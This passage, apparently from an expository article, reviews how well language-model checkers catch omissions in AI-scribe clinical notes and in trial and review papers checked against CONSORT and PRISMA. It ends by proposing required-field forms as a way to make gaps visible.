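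The inventory prompt's price appears to cover one run, but its results come from a vote of three runs. A single run caught slightly more omissions but had a false alarm rate of up to 9.8%. The pipeline's price drops to about $0.14 when several notes from the same consultation share one list of facts.

Fox and colleagues also chose both flagging rules after seeing some of the results. The pipeline did at least as well on the notes they hadn't used to devise its rule, where it caught 27.8% of the omissions.

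The pipeline may help less with a better model. When Gemini 3.1 Pro did the checking, the pipeline caught 22.1% of the omissions in the notes set aside for testing, and an ordinary Gemini judge caught 16.5%, both with a false-alarm rate of 2.1%.

### Results on notes from commercial AI scribes

Neither threshold carried over to real notes. The researchers ran both methods and the best ordinary judge on notes written by commercial AI scribes. They had confirmed an omission in 87 of these notes and found no errors in the other 174.

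| Method | Notes with a confirmed omission flagged | Notes with no confirmed error flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary judge | 29.9% | 9.8% |
| Pipeline | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| Inventory prompt with reasoning | 85.1% | 44.2% |

Both methods flagged far more notes of each kind than in the main test, probably because real notes leave out more. The pipeline marked an average of 2.0 facts as absent from each real note, compared with 1.1 from each test note. Some apparent false alarms may therefore be omissions that the researchers' strict review missed or rejected.

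A clinic could set a new threshold using its own notes. Flagging only notes that the inventory prompt scored below 8 caught 32.2% of the confirmed omissions, with 5.2% false alarms. But the researchers chose that threshold using the same notes, so it could do worse on new ones. A threshold that works for one scribe may also fail for another, since the original rule's false-alarm rate ranged from 30% to 71% across the three scribes.

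The pipeline's flags were still informative. It flagged 45 notes that had a confirmed omission, and in 34 of them it named a fact that matched the omitted one. The researchers judged the matches by shared words, so the count is approximate.

### Errors that the checks miss

The pipeline is weak on commissions because a note that contains every fact on the list still scores 100% if it also contains an invented diagnosis. The pipeline's paired discrimination on commissions was only 0.661, worse than any of the eight ordinary judges. A clinic that used it would need a second check that compares every statement in the note with the transcript. The inventory prompt, which includes both comparisons, reached 0.978.

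Neither method could find a fact that was missing from its proper place but restated elsewhere. The pipeline flagged none of these 57 notes, and the inventory prompt flagged four, about as many as its false-alarm rate would produce. This is partly because the check in the simpler pipeline counted a fact as present even if the note recorded it in an unexpected section. A narrower question, such as "Does the Allergies section record the penicillin allergy?", might find these cases. Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section separately but haven't tested this.

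### Checking papers against a published list

Medical researchers already have lists of what their papers should report. CONSORT covers randomised trials, in which researchers assign patients to treatments by chance, and PRISMA covers systematic reviews, which combine the results of many studies. A model that checks a paper against one of these lists can skip the enumeration step of enumerate-then-check.

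AI reviewers catch many more omissions when they are given a checklist of what should be reported. *Large language models for automated PRISMA 2020 adherence checking* (Kataoka, So and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on ten reviews. On average, the models caught 67% to 68% of the unreported items with the checklist, depending on its format, and 31% without it. The checklist also reduced false alarms, from 45% of the reported items to between 12% and 14%. Without the checklist, though, the models were right less than half the time overall, so they may often have misremembered what each item required.

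Even with the list, the models differed in strictness. GPT-4o caught 34% of the unreported items and wrongly flagged 3% of the reported ones, while GPT-5 caught 86% and wrongly flagged 23%. On some items, a model missed every omission. Of the 120 reviews Qwen3-Max checked, 92 didn't explain how they had tabulated or displayed their results, and it passed all 92 on that item. It may have treated the tables themselves as the explanation. In another comparison, *Large Language Models and the Analyses of Adherence to Reporting Guidelines*, four models also overestimated how fully reviews followed PRISMA, especially when the reporting was poor.

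Two studies of the CONSORT checklist asked models about missing items in different ways. In the first, *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT* (He, Bian and colleagues, 2025) gave 16 models the full text of 150 trial reports and asked each model to list the items that a report failed to meet and, separately, those that didn't apply. Most models had F1 scores above 0.85 for the items that the reports met, but none scored above 0.385 for the items that the reports failed to meet. GPT-4o scored 0.166 on those.

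Srinivasan, Berkowitz and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Analysis of Reporting Quality of Randomized Clinical Trial Articles*, asked the model about one item at a time and had it explain its reasoning before answering "met" or "not met". The published F1 scores of 0.84 to 0.89 for the three GPT-4 models seem to describe the items that the reports met, so they don't show how well the models found omissions. But the paper's other figures imply that GPT-4o caught about 86% of the unreported items and wrongly flagged 25% of the reported ones. That gives an F1 score of roughly 0.66 for unreported items, about four times GPT-4o's score in He's study.

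This fits the finding that closed checks matter more than the list, since the models in both studies worked from the same CONSORT items. But the comparison isn't controlled. Srinivasan's models reasoned before each verdict, and unreported items were more common in the 50 trial reports they checked, which makes a high F1 score easier to reach. The experts in the He study also marked items as failed when a report covered them inadequately, and these are harder to recognise than items a report never mentions.

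A closed question can still require judgement. Laï-king and Paroubek (2025), in *Evaluation of Clinical Trials Reporting Quality using Large Language Models*, asked a model whether the summary of a trial gave the eligibility criteria for participants. The summary described participants only as children of parents with a history of depression. Experts had accepted this as an answer, but with some versions of the prompt the model marked the criteria as missing.

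### What silence means

Some CONSORT items concern events that don't happen in every trial, such as a change to the methods after the trial began. If a report mentions no change, the researchers may have made none, or they may have made one without reporting it.

The two CONSORT studies disagreed about how to judge a paper's silence on a checklist item, so the same answer could be marked right in one and wrong in the other. In one, He and colleagues counted silence as a failure to report, and criticised models for answering that the item didn't apply. In the other, Srinivasan and colleagues thought the item often didn't apply, and criticised their model for calling it unreported. They eventually dropped four items of this kind from their analysis.

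Models also disagree about whether trial reports include the items on the CONSORT checklist. Tsybulnik, Gillette and Heston (2026), in *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance*, had three models score the same 20 trial reports. ChatGPT-4o gave them an average of 80.8%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 64.4% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 54.7%. The models disagreed most about whether a report explained why the trial had ended or stopped. The study had no human scores for comparison, so it can't show which model was right.

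Better wording could remove much of this confusion. If the item read "State any changes to the methods, or write 'none'", saying nothing about changes would always be an omission.

### Who writes the list

A reviewer that works through a list will probably miss anything that isn't on it. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) added seven items to the 2010 list, including how trial researchers assessed harms and handled missing data. All three CONSORT studies that scored whole trial reports used the 2010 list, and a report could have met every item on that list without explaining how the researchers had looked for side effects.

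A good list can take a lot of work. The revision began in 2020, and 317 people, including statisticians, doctors, journal editors and patient representatives, answered the first round of a survey on possible changes. Thirty experts then discussed the results. A software team or a clinic can't do this for every document, so it will often need a model to write at least part of the list.

A checklist works best when a source such as a transcript contains the required facts. Without such a source, checklists written by models often have gaps, and a model can't infer a rule from existing code if the programmers never followed it. The people responsible for the work can supply local rules, such as who may delete an account, and add an item whenever they find an omission the checklist didn't cover.

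### Forms with required fields

A form puts the list into the document itself, so that a missing item leaves a blank. A team could require one with every new function that changes or deletes data. For the account-deletion function without a permission check, it might look like this:

```
Who may use this function?          The account owner and administrators
Which line checks this?             
Which test shows a refusal?         
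```

The two blank fields are much easier to notice than a missing line of code. A simple program could reject any form with an empty field, without an AI reviewer.

The evidence for this idea is indirect. Marking each gap helped models on AbsenceBench, and a form can mark gaps without anyone finding them first, because its fields exist before anyone fills them in. Hopewell and colleagues also cite a review of 16,604 trials that found journals endorsing CONSORT published more complete reports on 25 of 27 items. But those journals may attract better authors, and endorsing a checklist doesn't mean requiring a completed form. Fox's experiments used notes without structured fields, so they can't show whether a form would help an AI judge.

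A completed form can also be wrong. An author in a hurry may write "not applicable" in every field, and a model may fill in a plausible line number for a check that doesn't exist. *CheckSupport* (2026) describes a tool in which a language model chooses the right reporting checklist for a paper and completes it. This could save authors a lot of work, but if the model wrongly marks an item as reported, readers won't see the blank that would have shown them the omission.

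Each answer should therefore point to something a reviewer can check, and "not applicable" should come with a reason. If the form lists line 4 as the permissions check, the reviewer can read line 4 and see whether it stops a stranger from deleting the account.
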